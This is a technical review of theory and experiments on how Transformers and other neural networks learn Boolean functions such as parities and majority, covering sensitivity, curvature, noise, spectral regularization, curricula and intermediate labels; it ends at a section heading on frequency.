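*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) replaces average sensitivity with the whole sensitivity profile, which counts how many inputs have each possible sensitivity. It focuses especially on inputs of sensitivity zero, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. A function whose outputs are set by fair coin tosses has one such input on average for any $n$, because each of the $2^n$ inputs has sensitivity zero with probability $2^{-n}$.

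Their theorem concerns a Transformer with ℓ layers of width d, bounded random weights and ε = 0. With probability 1, it has at least

$$n^{(d-1)/(2\ell)-5}$$

inputs of sensitivity zero once n is large enough. The proof resembles the last step of Hahn and Rofin's. For a given input, only a small part of the weight space produces a large blowup, and without one, no single bit has enough influence to change the answer by a fixed margin.

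Therefore, if every input to a function has at least one bit whose flip changes the answer, almost no setting of the transformer's weights can compute that function when n is large. This rules out the full parity and every sparse parity. It also rules out returning the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. Average sensitivity would not predict this last result, because the first bit has an average sensitivity of just 1. Majority is not ruled out, because on most inputs no single flip changes its answer.

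Yet when Kövér and colleagues trained Transformers on strings of 100 bits, every model learned majority and the first bit perfectly, while the models trained on the full parity failed. So the theorem's conclusion about the first bit does not apply at this length, and the failure on parity might have a different cause from the one in the theorem.

Inputs may need to be long before the theorem applies. With six layers and a width of 512, within the range that Kövér and colleagues tested, the bound is about $n^{37.6}$. Below roughly 310 bits this exceeds $2^n$, the total number of inputs, so the theorem cannot apply. For ε > 0, they also prove that every Transformer with bounded weights becomes a constant function on long enough inputs. But with ε = 0.00001, a common setting, a single layer can still magnify differences more than 300 times, so this result does not rule out sensitive functions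 at practical lengths.

The prediction for the first bit at long lengths also depends on the model. It conflicts with the calculation in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, although the two match for the full parity.

In these experiments, sparse parities gave results similar to those of the full parity, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Even if only five of 100 bits matter, there are about 75 million possible sets of five, and each model had only 10,000 training strings. The difficulty of finding the relevant bits could explain these failures even if sensitivity played no role.

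### Degree, weight size and curvature

Lintilhac and Shaikh construct one solution explicitly and calculate how sharp it is, rather than proving that every solution must be sharp. Their bounds hold at finite lengths and depend directly on degree.

For each parity of k bits in the target, an attention head puts a weight of about 1/k on each relevant bit and almost none on the rest. The resulting average can take k + 1 values. A layer with 4(k + 1) hidden units works as a lookup table that turns each value into the correct sign, and a second attention layer adds up the parities with their coefficients. Neighbouring averages are only 2/k apart and need opposite signs, so the table gets steeper as k increases. The weights get larger, and a small change in them does more damage. Lintilhac and Shaikh measure curvature by the sum of the second derivatives of the loss over all the weights, and prove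 that it is at most of order

$$(\text{number of parities})\times k^3.$$

Going from two-bit to five-bit parities raises this limit about 16 times.

The construction then gives a bound on the test error of any network that fits the data with smaller weights and less curvature. Trained networks met this condition easily, with values about 100 times smaller than the construction's. That supports the assumption, but it also means training finds quite different solutions. An upper limit on one construction can't show that a network must be sharp to compute high-degree functions.

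The numerical guarantees are weak as well. For ten two-bit parities on 20 bits, a version of the bound that relies partly on measurements becomes informative at 8,192 examples. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, although there are only about a million possible inputs.

### Training on noisy inputs

Low sensitivity protects a network against errors in its input. If each bit flips with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity. At p = 5%, the output of a function with average sensitivity 2 changes with probability at most 10%.

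Peters and colleagues studied errors in the training data instead. They computed each label from a clean input, then flipped some of the input's bits. They trained Transformers and LSTMs on the altered inputs with the original labels and tested them on clean inputs. For each function and noise level, they trained 300 networks of each kind, with different settings and random seeds.

The median Transformer did better than the best LSTM at learning the majority of three or five bits out of 20 to 50 from 2,000 examples, even at modest noise levels. Many runs of both architectures failed to learn a parity of four bits out of 20. On this task, the two did about equally well with clean data, but Transformers succeeded more often with noisy data.

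Single parities and majority on an odd number of bits are special cases because the true function is still the best predictor when the input is noisy. Noise multiplies the coefficient of every k-bit parity in the best prediction by $(1-2p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability that each bit flips. A single parity therefore shrinks but keeps the right sign. In most functions, the high-degree terms shrink more than the low-degree ones, and the best predictor for noisy inputs can be a different and simpler function.

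For example, suppose the target function is the AND of three bits, and noise flips each input bit with probability 25%. When all three noisy bits are true, the clean bits were all true with probability only $0.75^3$, or about 42%, so the best prediction is "false" for every input. A network that learns the noisy data as well as possible therefore learns a constant function, which has an average sensitivity of 0, compared with 0.75 for the AND.

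On random functions of a few bits, Transformers typically reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed on clean inputs, especially when the best noisy predictor was less sensitive than the true function. Peters and colleagues attribute this failure to the Transformers' preference for simple functions. But in cases like the AND above, the wrong function predicts the noisy data best, so a learner with no bias would also choose it. The bias matters when two functions predict the noisy data about equally well. Peters and colleagues built such a case, and the Transformers learned the wrong function. LSTMs, which have a weaker bias toward simplicity, also failed on random functions.

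### Noise stability as an alternative

Haris and colleagues argue that noise stability is a better measure of simplicity than average sensitivity. Noise stability is the average product of a function's outputs on an input and on a noisy copy of that input. One reason is that average sensitivity depends on flipping bits and has no natural counterpart for real-valued inputs, whereas noise stability can use Gaussian noise instead of bit flips.

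Haris and colleagues' other objection is that average sensitivity does not explain how few inputs matter to a language model. Friedgut's theorem implies that a function with low average sensitivity is close to one that depends on a limited number of bits. For sequences of 256 tokens, they calculated a limit of 1,024 influential tokens, which is more than the sequence contains. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, they found only five to ten tokens with a large influence, usually including the first and the last. This is a weakness of the theorem more than of the measure. Average sensitivity is the sum of the influences of the individual bits, and Haris and colleagues found that a few tokens dominate by examining those influences separately.

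The case for noise stability is stronger for bounding the energy at high degrees. The energy at degree K and above is at most the average sensitivity divided by K, but a little energy at a very high degree can make this bound loose. Suppose 95% of a function's energy is at degree 1 and 5% is at degree 200. Its average sensitivity is about 11, so the bound allows up to 73% of the energy at degree 15 and above. Noise stability with 5% of the bits flipped lowers this to 18%, because it counts the energy of a degree-200 term at most once, while average sensitivity multiplies that energy by 200.

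For real models, the two bounds on the energy at degree 15 and above were:

| Model | From average sensitivity | From noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| BERT | 4% | 2% |
| RoBERTa | 19% | 2% |
| Gemma | 4.3% | 1.6% |

The advantage disappears when flips are very rare, because the two bounds then coincide. For the majority of five bits, more noise makes the stability bound slightly worse. Haris and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that rewards noise stability. This term shortened the time to generalization by about 35% on algorithmic tasks that included sparse parity, and by about 75% on next-token prediction.

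### Parities of half the bits

The theory of sharp minima predicts difficulty when a parity involves a fixed share of a long input. Paren tested parities of half the bits, but only on inputs of up to 30 bits. It compared a small GPT with three blocks to a three-layer multilayer perceptron. Most runs lasted 10,000 steps with batches of 256, or 2.56 million examples counting repeats. The runs differed in how many distinct examples the training set held, and so in how often the network saw each one. In the last row of the table, every batch was a new random draw.

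| Training examples | 10 bits | 12 bits | 14 bits | 16 bits | 18 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 24,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| 80,000 | 100% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 50% |
| New draws at every step | 79% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The figures are the GPT's test accuracies, averaged over at least five runs. The GPT did best with 8,000 examples, each repeated about 320 times. With newly drawn examples, it learned nothing on inputs of 12 bits or more. The perceptron showed no such reversal. It learned 16-bit inputs reliably from 8,000 examples and 22-bit inputs from 80,000, in the same number of steps.

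The GPT failed in two ways at 18 bits. With 2,400 examples, it fitted 99% of the training labels but did little better than guessing on new inputs, so it had memorized the training labels. With 80,000 examples, it fitted only 51% of the training labels. The additional data prevented memorization, but the network still did not learn the parity.

### Why repetition helps

Paren attributes the slow learning to the greater diversity of large datasets, but that can't be the whole explanation at 12 bits. A random set of 80,000 examples contains nearly all 4,096 possible inputs, each about 20 times. A stream of new examples draws on the same inputs with the same labels, yet accuracy was 98% with the fixed set and 50% with the stream.

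Training on a fixed set differs from training on new draws in how evenly the inputs occur. In the fixed set, some inputs appear 15 times and others 25, and this imbalance is the same on every pass through the data. The accidental correlations between parities that any fixed sample creates therefore last throughout training. They are typically about 0.011 for 8,000 examples and 0.0035 for 80,000. With new draws, these correlations change from batch to batch and average out.

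*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of this kind. Liu and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset can speed up training on a range of algorithmic tasks, and they argue that sampling biases help the layers grow in suitable proportions. A parity of six bits gives almost no gradient at the start, so even an accidental correlation may get the weights moving. This would also explain why smaller datasets help more, until they are so small that the network memorizes them. The effect appeared in several architectures, so it is unclear why Paren's perceptron did not benefit.

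If small datasets mainly help at the start, training could begin with one and switch to a larger one later. Paren tried this with 80,000 examples. Using only a tenth of them for the first 90% of training worked better than switching earlier.

### Longer training with more data

More data helped in another set of runs, in which Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the dataset size so that the GPT saw every example about 320 times.

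| Training examples | Steps | Longest input learned almost perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 3,000 | 14 bits |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 16 bits |
| 24,000 | 30,000 | 16 bits |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 18 bits |
| 240,000 | 300,000 | 20 bits |

Even with 300,000 steps, the GPT did not reach the 22 bits that the perceptron learned in 10,000.

Paren concludes that larger datasets still slow the GPT down when it has only partly learned the task. This is based on 22-bit runs in which training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 examples but 77% with 240,000, even though the larger dataset got ten times as many training steps. But test accuracy rose from 60% to 70% with the larger dataset. The higher training accuracy on the small dataset mostly reflects memorization, so it is weak evidence of how fast the network learned the parity. The test averages also come from few runs. If each run either learns the parity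 or stays at chance, 60% means one success in five and 70% means two.

### Wrong labels and competing parities

Paren also flipped up to 40% of the labels so that they disagreed with the parity. The GPT lost less accuracy than the perceptron as this noise increased, but more as the parity covered more bits. The perceptron often memorized the flipped labels.

Average sensitivity can't explain the GPT's tolerance here. For a parity of exactly half the bits, every input agrees with half its neighbours and differs from the other half. Reversing one label swaps the two halves, so memorizing an isolated error leaves the average sensitivity unchanged. A parity of half the bits also has the same average sensitivity as a typical random function, n/2. Yet both networks learned the 16-bit case from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs. Something other than a preference for low average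 sensitivity must have led them to the parity.

In a harder test, the input held six separate parities. Five covered few bits and matched the label 60% of the time, while the sixth covered more bits and always matched it. With 8,000 examples and 100,000 steps, both the perceptron and the GPT fitted the data but usually failed to use the reliable parity when it covered ten or more bits. When training used new examples at every step, the perceptron improved, but the GPT often did worse. On another dataset, with five parities that became more reliable as they grew, the GPT did better than the perceptron with little data but worse with more.

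### Limits of the comparison

The two networks differ in much more than attention. The GPT has about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptron, and only the GPT was trained with weight decay, dropout and gradient clipping. Its learning rate was a third of the perceptron's, although raising it to the same value did not change the main pattern.

The GPT's size probably didn't hold it back. The smallest perceptron had about 2,000 parameters and learned 18-bit inputs from new draws, while the smallest GPT had about 40,000 and struggled with eight bits. Regularization is a more plausible cause. Dropout randomly switched off a tenth of the GPT's activations during training, and losing a single relevant bit makes a parity wrong. Dropout and weight decay also discourage memorization, so they could account for some of the GPT's tolerance of wrong labels. Training the GPT without them would help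 separate their effects from the effect of attention.

The GPT is also a decoder, in which positions cannot attend to later ones, whereas Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers encoders. The GPT's failures are consistent with their theory but do not test it directly.

### How well attention finds the relevant bits

Paren notes that the perceptron's greater efficiency is not what theoretical work on attention might suggest. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that a one-layer Transformer can find the relevant bits of a two-bit parity in a single gradient step (*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, 2025). The number of trainable parameters grows only as a power of log n, while a fully connected network needs at least on the order of n.

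Their model has two attention heads. Each computes a weighted average of the input bits, with weights that depend only on position, and the output is the product of the two averages, with its sign reversed to match the labels. Training only has to shift attention to the right positions, because the product is built into the model. Suppose each head starts with equal weights of 1/n. Two of the n² products of two bits in the output then match the target, so the correlation between output and label is 2/n². Increasing the attention on the relevant bits raises this correlation, and a step size larger than n² compensates for the weak signal. The theorem uses the exact gradient over the whole cube, so there is no sampling noise. It also requires position vectors of width at least $(\log n)^4$, which is smaller than n only above about 5,500 bits if the logarithm is natural.

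The result does not carry over to Paren's task. A version of the model with k heads would start with a correlation of $k!/n^k$, which is 0.0078 for two bits among 16. For eight bits among 16, it is 0.0000094, about 800 times smaller, and it shrinks exponentially as the input grows. Attention can find a few relevant bits easily because each head only has to find one position, but a parity over many bits gives no usable signal until many heads are partly right at once.

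*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) finds a similar divide for AND and OR when the number of relevant bits is proportional to n. A single attention head can identify all the relevant bits in one gradient step if the training data include intermediate results. The paper proves that training the same model on only the final answers is infeasible.

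## Methods that help networks learn high-degree terms

Some real targets have enough energy at high degrees for low-degree bias to matter. One example is the Entacmaea quadricolor fluorescent protein. Biologists measured the brightness of every variant that combines 13 possible mutations. Each variant is a string of 13 bits, so the 8,192 measurements give the exact Fourier spectrum. Gorji and colleagues took the 100 largest coefficients and calculated how their energy divides between the degrees:

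| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of energy | 14.2% | 76.2% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

A degree-3 term describes an effect of three mutations together that their separate and pairwise effects do not explain. Gorji and colleagues call the energy at degrees 3 and 4 (9.1% in total) comparable to that at degree 1 (14.2%), but degree 2 has more energy than all the other degrees combined. For this protein, a network that learned only degrees 1 and 2 would still capture about 90% of the energy.

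### A penalty on the spectrum

The protein's spectrum is also sparse. Gorji and colleagues cite the original measurements, in which 1% of the coefficients explained 96% of the variation in brightness. Sparse-spectrum regularization exploits this property by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{mean squared error}+\lambda\sum_S|\hat N(S)|,$$

where $\hat N(S)$ is the network's coefficient on the parity of S and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number of nonzero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the sum of absolute values takes its place. Amirali Aghazadeh and others introduced this penalty in 2021 under the name Epistatic Net, after epistasis, the biologists' term for interactions between mutations.

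In the ten-bit experiment, the penalty let the network recover all five parities from 200 examples. To see why, suppose the labels come from a single five-bit parity. The 386 parities of degree 4 or less can normally fit any 200 labels exactly. But the average product of the labels with any one of these parities is small, typically about 0.22 at the largest. A combination that fits the labels must have an average product of 1 with them, so the absolute values of its coefficients must add up to at least 1/0.22, or about 4.5. The true parity fits with a single coefficient of 1. A penalty on squared coefficients would barely separate the two solutions, because the squares can add up to only about 1.1 for the low-degree fit, compared with 1 for the true parity.

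The computation needed for the penalty grows exponentially with $n$, because every gradient step uses the full spectrum and therefore the network's output on all $2^n$ inputs. These inputs need no labels, since the penalty depends only on the network. EN-S, a version that needs less computation, trains normally for an epoch and then estimates a sparse spectrum from a subset of inputs. In tests by Gorji and colleagues, this estimate took more than half of each epoch's running time.

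### Random buckets

HashWH, the method of Gorji and colleagues, avoids this computation by hashing the coefficients into random groups, called buckets, and penalizing the sum of each bucket instead of each coefficient. At each gradient step, it draws b new random strings, evaluates the network on their $2^b$ exclusive-or combinations, and transforms the outputs into bucket sums. It then adds the absolute values of these sums, multiplied by λ, to the loss.

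For example, suppose n = 3, b = 2 and the network computes $x_1-x_2x_3$. The absolute values of its coefficients add up to 2. If the random strings are 110 and 011, their combinations are 000, 110, 011 and 101. All four have an even number of ones, so $x_1x_2x_3=1$ on each of them, which means $x_1=x_2x_3$. The two terms therefore collide in the same bucket. Their coefficients, 1 and −1, cancel, so the network outputs zero on all four inputs and the penalty is 0 instead of 2.

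If the strings are 100 and 010 instead, the third bit is +1 on all four inputs. The outputs are 0, −2, 2 and 0, and the transform returns 1 in one bucket, −1 in another and 0 in the other two. The penalty is now 2, as it should be.

A collision can also push a coefficient away from zero. If coefficients of 1 and −0.5 share a bucket, their sum is 0.5, so the penalty lowers both, and the −0.5 becomes more negative. Drawing new random strings at every step keeps the same pair from colliding each time. With 25 large coefficients, the chance that a given one collides with another is at most 19% for b = 7, 2.3% for b = 10 and 0.3% for b = 13. These settings need 128, 1,024 and 8,192 extra network evaluations per step, respectively, regardless of n.

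### Results of the penalty

On the ten-bit targets, HashWH with 256 buckets learned more of the high-degree terms than the unregularized network and put less energy on wrong low-degree ones. Gorji and colleagues also tested inputs of n = 25, 50 and 100 bits. Each target had 25 random parities with degrees from 1 to 5 and coefficients between −1 and 1, and the training sets ranged from 25n to 200n examples. HashWH predicted held-out data better than the unregularized network and EN-S at every input length and training-set size, and it reached a given accuracy far sooner than EN-S.

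At 50 and 100 bits, HashWH still explained at most about half of the variation in the held-out data, even with thousands of examples.

The four real datasets were:

| Dataset | Bits | Quantity to predict | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea | 13 | Brightness of a fluorescent protein | 40–200 |
| SGEMM | 40 | Running time of a matrix product on a graphics card | 40–200 |
| GB1 | 80 | Fitness of variants of a bacterial protein | 200–2,000 |
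| avGFP | 236 | Brightness of green fluorescent protein | 200–2,000 |

HashWH did better than the standard network, EN-S, two tree-based methods and Lasso (a sparse linear regression) on nearly all datasets and training-set sizes. The margin was sometimes smaller than on the synthetic targets. Gorji and colleagues suggest this is partly because real data have less energy at high degrees.

Not all of the gains are evidence that the network found a sparse spectrum. GB1 has four sites with 20 possible amino acids each, and the encoding uses one bit for each amino acid at each site, or 80 bits in total. Only 160,000 of the $2^{80}$ bit strings describe a protein, so the labels do not determine a spectrum over the whole cube, and nearly all the inputs on which HashWH evaluates the network do not correspond to any protein. The standard network also had no dropout or batch normalization, so part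 of the gain may come from using any regularizer at all.

In a separate test, Gorji and colleagues fitted random forests, which average many decision trees, to large samples of the Entacmaea and SGEMM data and computed the forests' exact spectra. They then deleted coefficients, starting either with the smallest or with those of the highest degree. For the same number of remaining coefficients, keeping the large ones gave better predictions than keeping the low-degree ones.

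For Entacmaea, this result is almost guaranteed mathematically. The data cover the whole cube evenly, so by Parseval's identity, deleting the smallest coefficients changes the fitted function least. The SGEMM result is more informative because its inputs are far from uniform. But both forests were trained on thousands of examples. With 100 examples, a learner can't identify which high-degree coefficients are large, so favoring low-degree terms could still work better.

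### When the target is not sparse

The penalty builds in the assumption that a few parities carry most of the target's energy, whatever their degree. This assumption can hurt when a low-degree target has many terms. For example, the absolute coefficients of the majority of five bits add up to 3.5, while those of the five-bit parity add up to 1, so the penalty favours the parity even though majority has most of its energy at degree 1.

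Aghazadeh, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces*, analyse the penalty for targets with few terms. They prove near-optimal accuracy wherever training stops, provided that the gradient of the true error on the sample always points clearly away from the correct weights. They report that their conditions hold in experiments with many nonlinear functions. But an ordinary network cannot meet the gradient condition at every setting of its weights, because swapping two different hidden units gives other weights that fit perfectly, and the gradient there is zero. They also prove a version under a weaker condition, for solutions that nearly fit the training data.

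The penalty also does not help when the gradient has no usable signal. It does not depend on the labels, so its gradient is the same whichever parity produced them. The part of the gradient that identifies a parity of 15 bits among 30 is as small as it would be without the penalty. Sparse regularization addresses a shortage of data, and the experiments that support it go only up to degree 5.

### Biased inputs

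A change in the input distribution can create the missing signal. On uniform inputs, a parity of two or more bits has no correlation with any single bit. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, instead let each bit equal +1 with probability p, so that its mean is μ = 2p − 1. The covariance between the parity and bit i is then

$$\mu^{k-1}-\mu^{k+1}\ \text{ if } i \text{ is in } S,\qquad 0\ \text{ if it is not.}$$

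The first term is the mean of $\chi_S x_i$, which is the product of the other k − 1 bits. The second is the product of the separate means of $\chi_S$ and $x_i$.

Suppose that k = 20 and each bit is +1 with probability p = 97.5%. On average, only 0.5 of the 20 relevant bits are −1, so the label is usually +1. When a given relevant bit is −1, the other 19 are often all +1, and the label is −1 in 69% of cases. When a given irrelevant bit is −1, the label is −1 in only 32% of cases. The network can therefore identify the relevant bits one at a time.

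The bias must be strong for a large parity. The table gives the correlation between a 20-bit parity and one of its bits, and the number of examples needed for this correlation to be four times the sampling noise.

| Share of bits equal to +1 | Correlation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 75% | 0.0000017 | 6 trillion |
| 90% | 0.009 | 210,000 |
| 95% | 0.06 | 4,500 |
| 97.5% | 0.13 | 1,000 |

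The bias in effect turns the parity into a staircase function. Write each bit as its mean plus a deviation, $x_i=\mu+z_i$. A two-bit parity becomes

$$x_1x_2=\mu^2+\mu z_1+\mu z_2+z_1z_2,$$

which contains single-bit terms as well as the product. A larger parity likewise contains a term for every subset of its bits.

A network trained only on biased inputs can fit them perfectly without learning to compute the parity on typical uniform inputs. With 100 bits and p = 97.5%, a biased input contains 2.5 −1s on average, while a uniform input contains about 50. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore train the network first on biased inputs, so that it finds the relevant bits, and then on uniform inputs, so that it learns how to combine them.

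They tested this on a parity of 20 bits among 100, which has about $5\times10^{20}$ candidate sets. The network had one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs. With p = 97.5% in the first stage, it learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at 50% throughout the biased stage and fell quickly after the switch. Without the biased stage, the network did no better than guessing after 25,000 epochs. In a test on a ten-bit parity, training was faster when p was close to 0 or 100%, but failed near 50% and at 0.1% and 99.9%, where the bits hardly vary.

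Cornacchia and Mossel also prove that training in two stages can reduce the computation needed to learn a parity of even degree k to a fixed power of n, even as k grows. For the hinge loss, that power is about 19, so the theorem describes how the computation grows but gives no useful guarantee at practical sizes. With a less common loss based on covariance, the computation needed is about $n^3k^8$.

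The method works without knowledge of S, but the experimenter must be able to choose inputs and get their labels. It also assumes that the same rule applies to biased and uniform inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel define Hamming mixtures, which follow one parity when the input has few +1s and an unrelated parity otherwise. For any fixed number of stages, the method fails on some Hamming mixture because the early stages reveal the wrong bits.

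For many low-degree targets, the biased stage does not help. If the target is the majority function on 99 bits, virtually every input with p = 97.5% has the label +1, so the network learns a constant. A single-bit term is easy to learn from uniform inputs, but its bit equals −1 in only one in 40 examples during the biased stage.

### Inputs built around the parity

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses a distribution with an even stronger signal. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the bits of S are either all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are uniform. For odd k, the label in this second half equals the common value of the bits in S. The average product of the label and a bit is therefore 1/2 for each relevant bit and 0 for each irrelevant bit, regardless of n and k.

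Gradient descent on a two-layer network provably learns some very sparse parities. The first step makes the relevant weights large in many hidden units, and later steps combine those units. The proof covers only parities of k variables among n inputs where k is at most a constant times the tenth root of n, which is about 4 when n is a million.

They also prove that no method based on fixed features can learn all the parities in this family unless the number of features or the size of their weights is exponential in k. This restriction is weak for small k. At k = 7, the bound rules nothing out for a method with about 8,200 features and a total weight norm of 1.

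An experiment on handwritten digits gives more practical support. Each input was a strip of digit images, labeled with the parity of the digits' sum. With one digit, an ordinary network and several fixed-feature models did about equally well. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while the fixed-feature models barely beat guessing.

The artificial distribution reveals a lot about S, because constructing it requires knowing S. It is more useful as evidence about which natural data make parities easy to learn than as a method for finding an unknown parity.

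### Curricula on a fixed dataset

Training on existing examples in a chosen order can help and requires no new labels. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, study a dataset that mixes sparse inputs, which have few −1s, with dense ones. They prove that in some settings a two-layer ReLU network learns parities of large degree if it trains on the sparse inputs first. If the same data is in random order, any fully connected network, even a wider or deeper one, needs additional training steps to learn them.

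This works only if the dataset contains sparse inputs. A uniform input of 100 bits has five or fewer −1s with probability $6\times10^{-23}$, so an ordinary uniform sample contains no such inputs.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* uses a degree curriculum with more gradual stages. The network first trains on the examples with at most $r_1$ inputs equal to −1. Once the loss falls below 0.001, the limit rises to $r_2$, and so on until the training set includes every example. Each stage leaves the network with a low-degree function, and the next stage adds higher-degree terms to it, much as in a staircase.

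The experiments used the full parity of 16 bits, with limits of 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the full parity of 30 bits, with the limit rising by one each time. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed in both cases. On 30 bits, a fully connected network learned the parity with the curriculum but not from as many as 100,000 examples in random order.

The early stages must have had almost no examples. Of 100,000 uniform 30-bit examples, only about 16 have five or fewer −1s, and probably none has fewer than three. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from the middle stages. The full parity depends only on the number of −1s, so at each of those stages the network has to fit one more value of that count. According to the paper, the method should work better if the experimenter can request labels for sparse inputs.

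Both curricula assume that inputs with few −1s are simpler versions of the same problem. This is true for parity, because a bit equal to +1 leaves the product unchanged. For majority, all the early examples have the same label, so the curriculum only delays training on the informative ones.

### Units that multiply

A network can also have multiplication built in. In a product unit, the output includes products of inputs as well as a weighted sum. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* tests networks whose units compute

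$$\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{i\le j}w_{ij}\,x_ix_j$$

and have no activation function. Each layer of such units can double the degree, so two layers reach degree 4, three reach degree 8 and four reach degree 16.

The difficulty is that a layer of 128 units with 128 inputs has about a million pair weights, one for each pair of inputs to each unit. In this paper's networks, each pair weight is a fixed number times the difference between a value for the pair and a value for the receiving unit, so training adjusts only about 8,400 values.

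The tests covered parities of 1 to 17 bits. The networks reached perfect accuracy up to the degree their depth allowed and fell to chance immediately above it. The drop is sharp because lower-degree terms cannot even partly approximate a parity on the whole Boolean cube.

Training used all $2^n$ inputs, so the experiment has no held-out test and shows only that product networks can fit parities. The ReLU networks had 10 or 16 hidden units while the product networks had 128, which exaggerates the product networks' advantage.

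This method relies on knowing that the target is a polynomial in the inputs with degree below a given limit. When the limit is low, the network can still represent a low-degree target but cannot fit spurious high-degree terms. A network with more layers can fit those terms.

### Activations that oscillate

One cosine unit can compute a parity of any size. If q is the number of bits in S that equal −1, the parity over S is cos(πq), and q is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network needs about k units to compute a parity of k bits. But the cosine unit still needs the right weights, and the variance bound on the gradient applies to every differentiable network, so an oscillating activation alone is not enough to find an unknown S.

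Increasing the variance of a network's input weights can weaken its low-degree bias. Suppose a wide network of cosine units has random phases and Gaussian input weights of variance σ², and only its last layer is trained. Each extra bit in a parity then multiplies its kernel eigenvalue by tanh(σ²). Setting σ² = 1/n gives the exponential kernel, under which each extra degree takes about n times as long to learn. With σ² = 1, each extra degree takes only 1.3 times as long. On ten bits, raising σ² from 1/n to 1 reduces the share of a random network function's energy at degree 2 or below from 94.5% to 12%.

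Increasing σ² makes high-degree parities easier to learn but low-degree ones harder. As σ² grows, the eigenvalues become equal, and the fixed total learnability spreads evenly over all 1,024 parities. With 200 examples, the expected learned coefficient rises from 0.03 to 0.2 for a five-bit parity and falls from 1.00 to 0.2 for a single-bit term.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learn the activation function from data. They define it by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the activation held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the activation to improve the network's predictions on validation data.

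On modular addition, the learned activation looked like a sine wave, and training converged about ten times as fast as with ReLUs. Adding two bits modulo 2 gives their parity, but the experiments used larger moduli and did not test Boolean parities. A single activation learned jointly on 22 algorithmic tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% for ReLUs. Some networks with learned activations later overfitted and lost accuracy, while ReLU networks that had learned a task stayed accurate on it.

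On image classification, the search brought almost no improvement. It started from a ReLU and ended with a smooth variant very similar to the widely used GeLU. Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias of ReLUs suits images but not every kind of data. Their method doesn't require knowing the target's degree in advance, but it does require validation data and many training runs.

The choice of initial weights can also encode prior knowledge. Abbe and colleagues made the full parity learnable by starting the weights at exactly ±1, which amounts to assuming that every bit matters equally.

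### Labels for the intermediate steps

Intermediate labels can break a large parity into small ones. Take the relevant bits in order and let $z_j$ be the product of the first j of them. Then

$$z_j=z_{j-1}\times(\text{the next relevant bit}),$$

so each step is a parity of only two values. For 15 relevant bits among 30, a learner with only the final label faces 155 million candidate sets. With a label for every $z_j$, it has to find one pair at a time among the input bits and the earlier results, and there are never more than 903 pairs.

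*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves that a one-layer Transformer with these labels learns the parity in one gradient update if it is trained with teacher forcing, which means it receives the correct earlier results at each step.

When the network uses its own earlier results, errors accumulate, because each wrong step reverses the final answer. In a chain of 29 steps that are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, the final answer is right only 78% of the time. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, the final answer is right 97% of the time. The paper proves that a Transformer can also learn efficiently without teacher forcing if training uses additional data to check the intermediate steps for consistency.

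In the game of NIM, showing the network an earlier board can help in a similar way to an intermediate label. Players take turns removing tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. To play perfectly, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and leaves an even number of ones in every column. With 20 heaps, checking each column means computing the parity of 20 bits. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) gives the network both the current board and the one before it. Only one heap differs between the two boards, so if every column had an even number of ones on the earlier board, comparing that heap's old and new sizes shows which columns now have an odd number.

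Riis trained networks on a million examples with 20 heaps of four bits each. The network given both the earlier and current boards learned to restore the even columns, but the one given only the current board had low accuracy. This method works only if the earlier board had even columns, a condition that gives the network the answer to the hard part of the problem in advance.

Intermediate labels supply more prior knowledge than any of the other methods, since whoever writes them must already know which bits matter. They are useful for teaching a network a known procedure, such as computing the running parity of a whole string, but not for discovering an unknown parity. A target of degree 1 or 2 has no smaller parities worth labelling, so the intermediate steps only add computation. To learn majority, the network would need labels for a running count rather than a running parity.

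## How degree compares with other measures of simplicity

Many studies conclude that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, but they measure simplicity in different ways. A simple function may be one with low frequency, a short description, few departures from a linear classifier, or a single easy feature that predicts the label. These measures often agree with degree but differ sharply on parities, so parities are useful for telling them apart.

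### Frequency on continuous inputs

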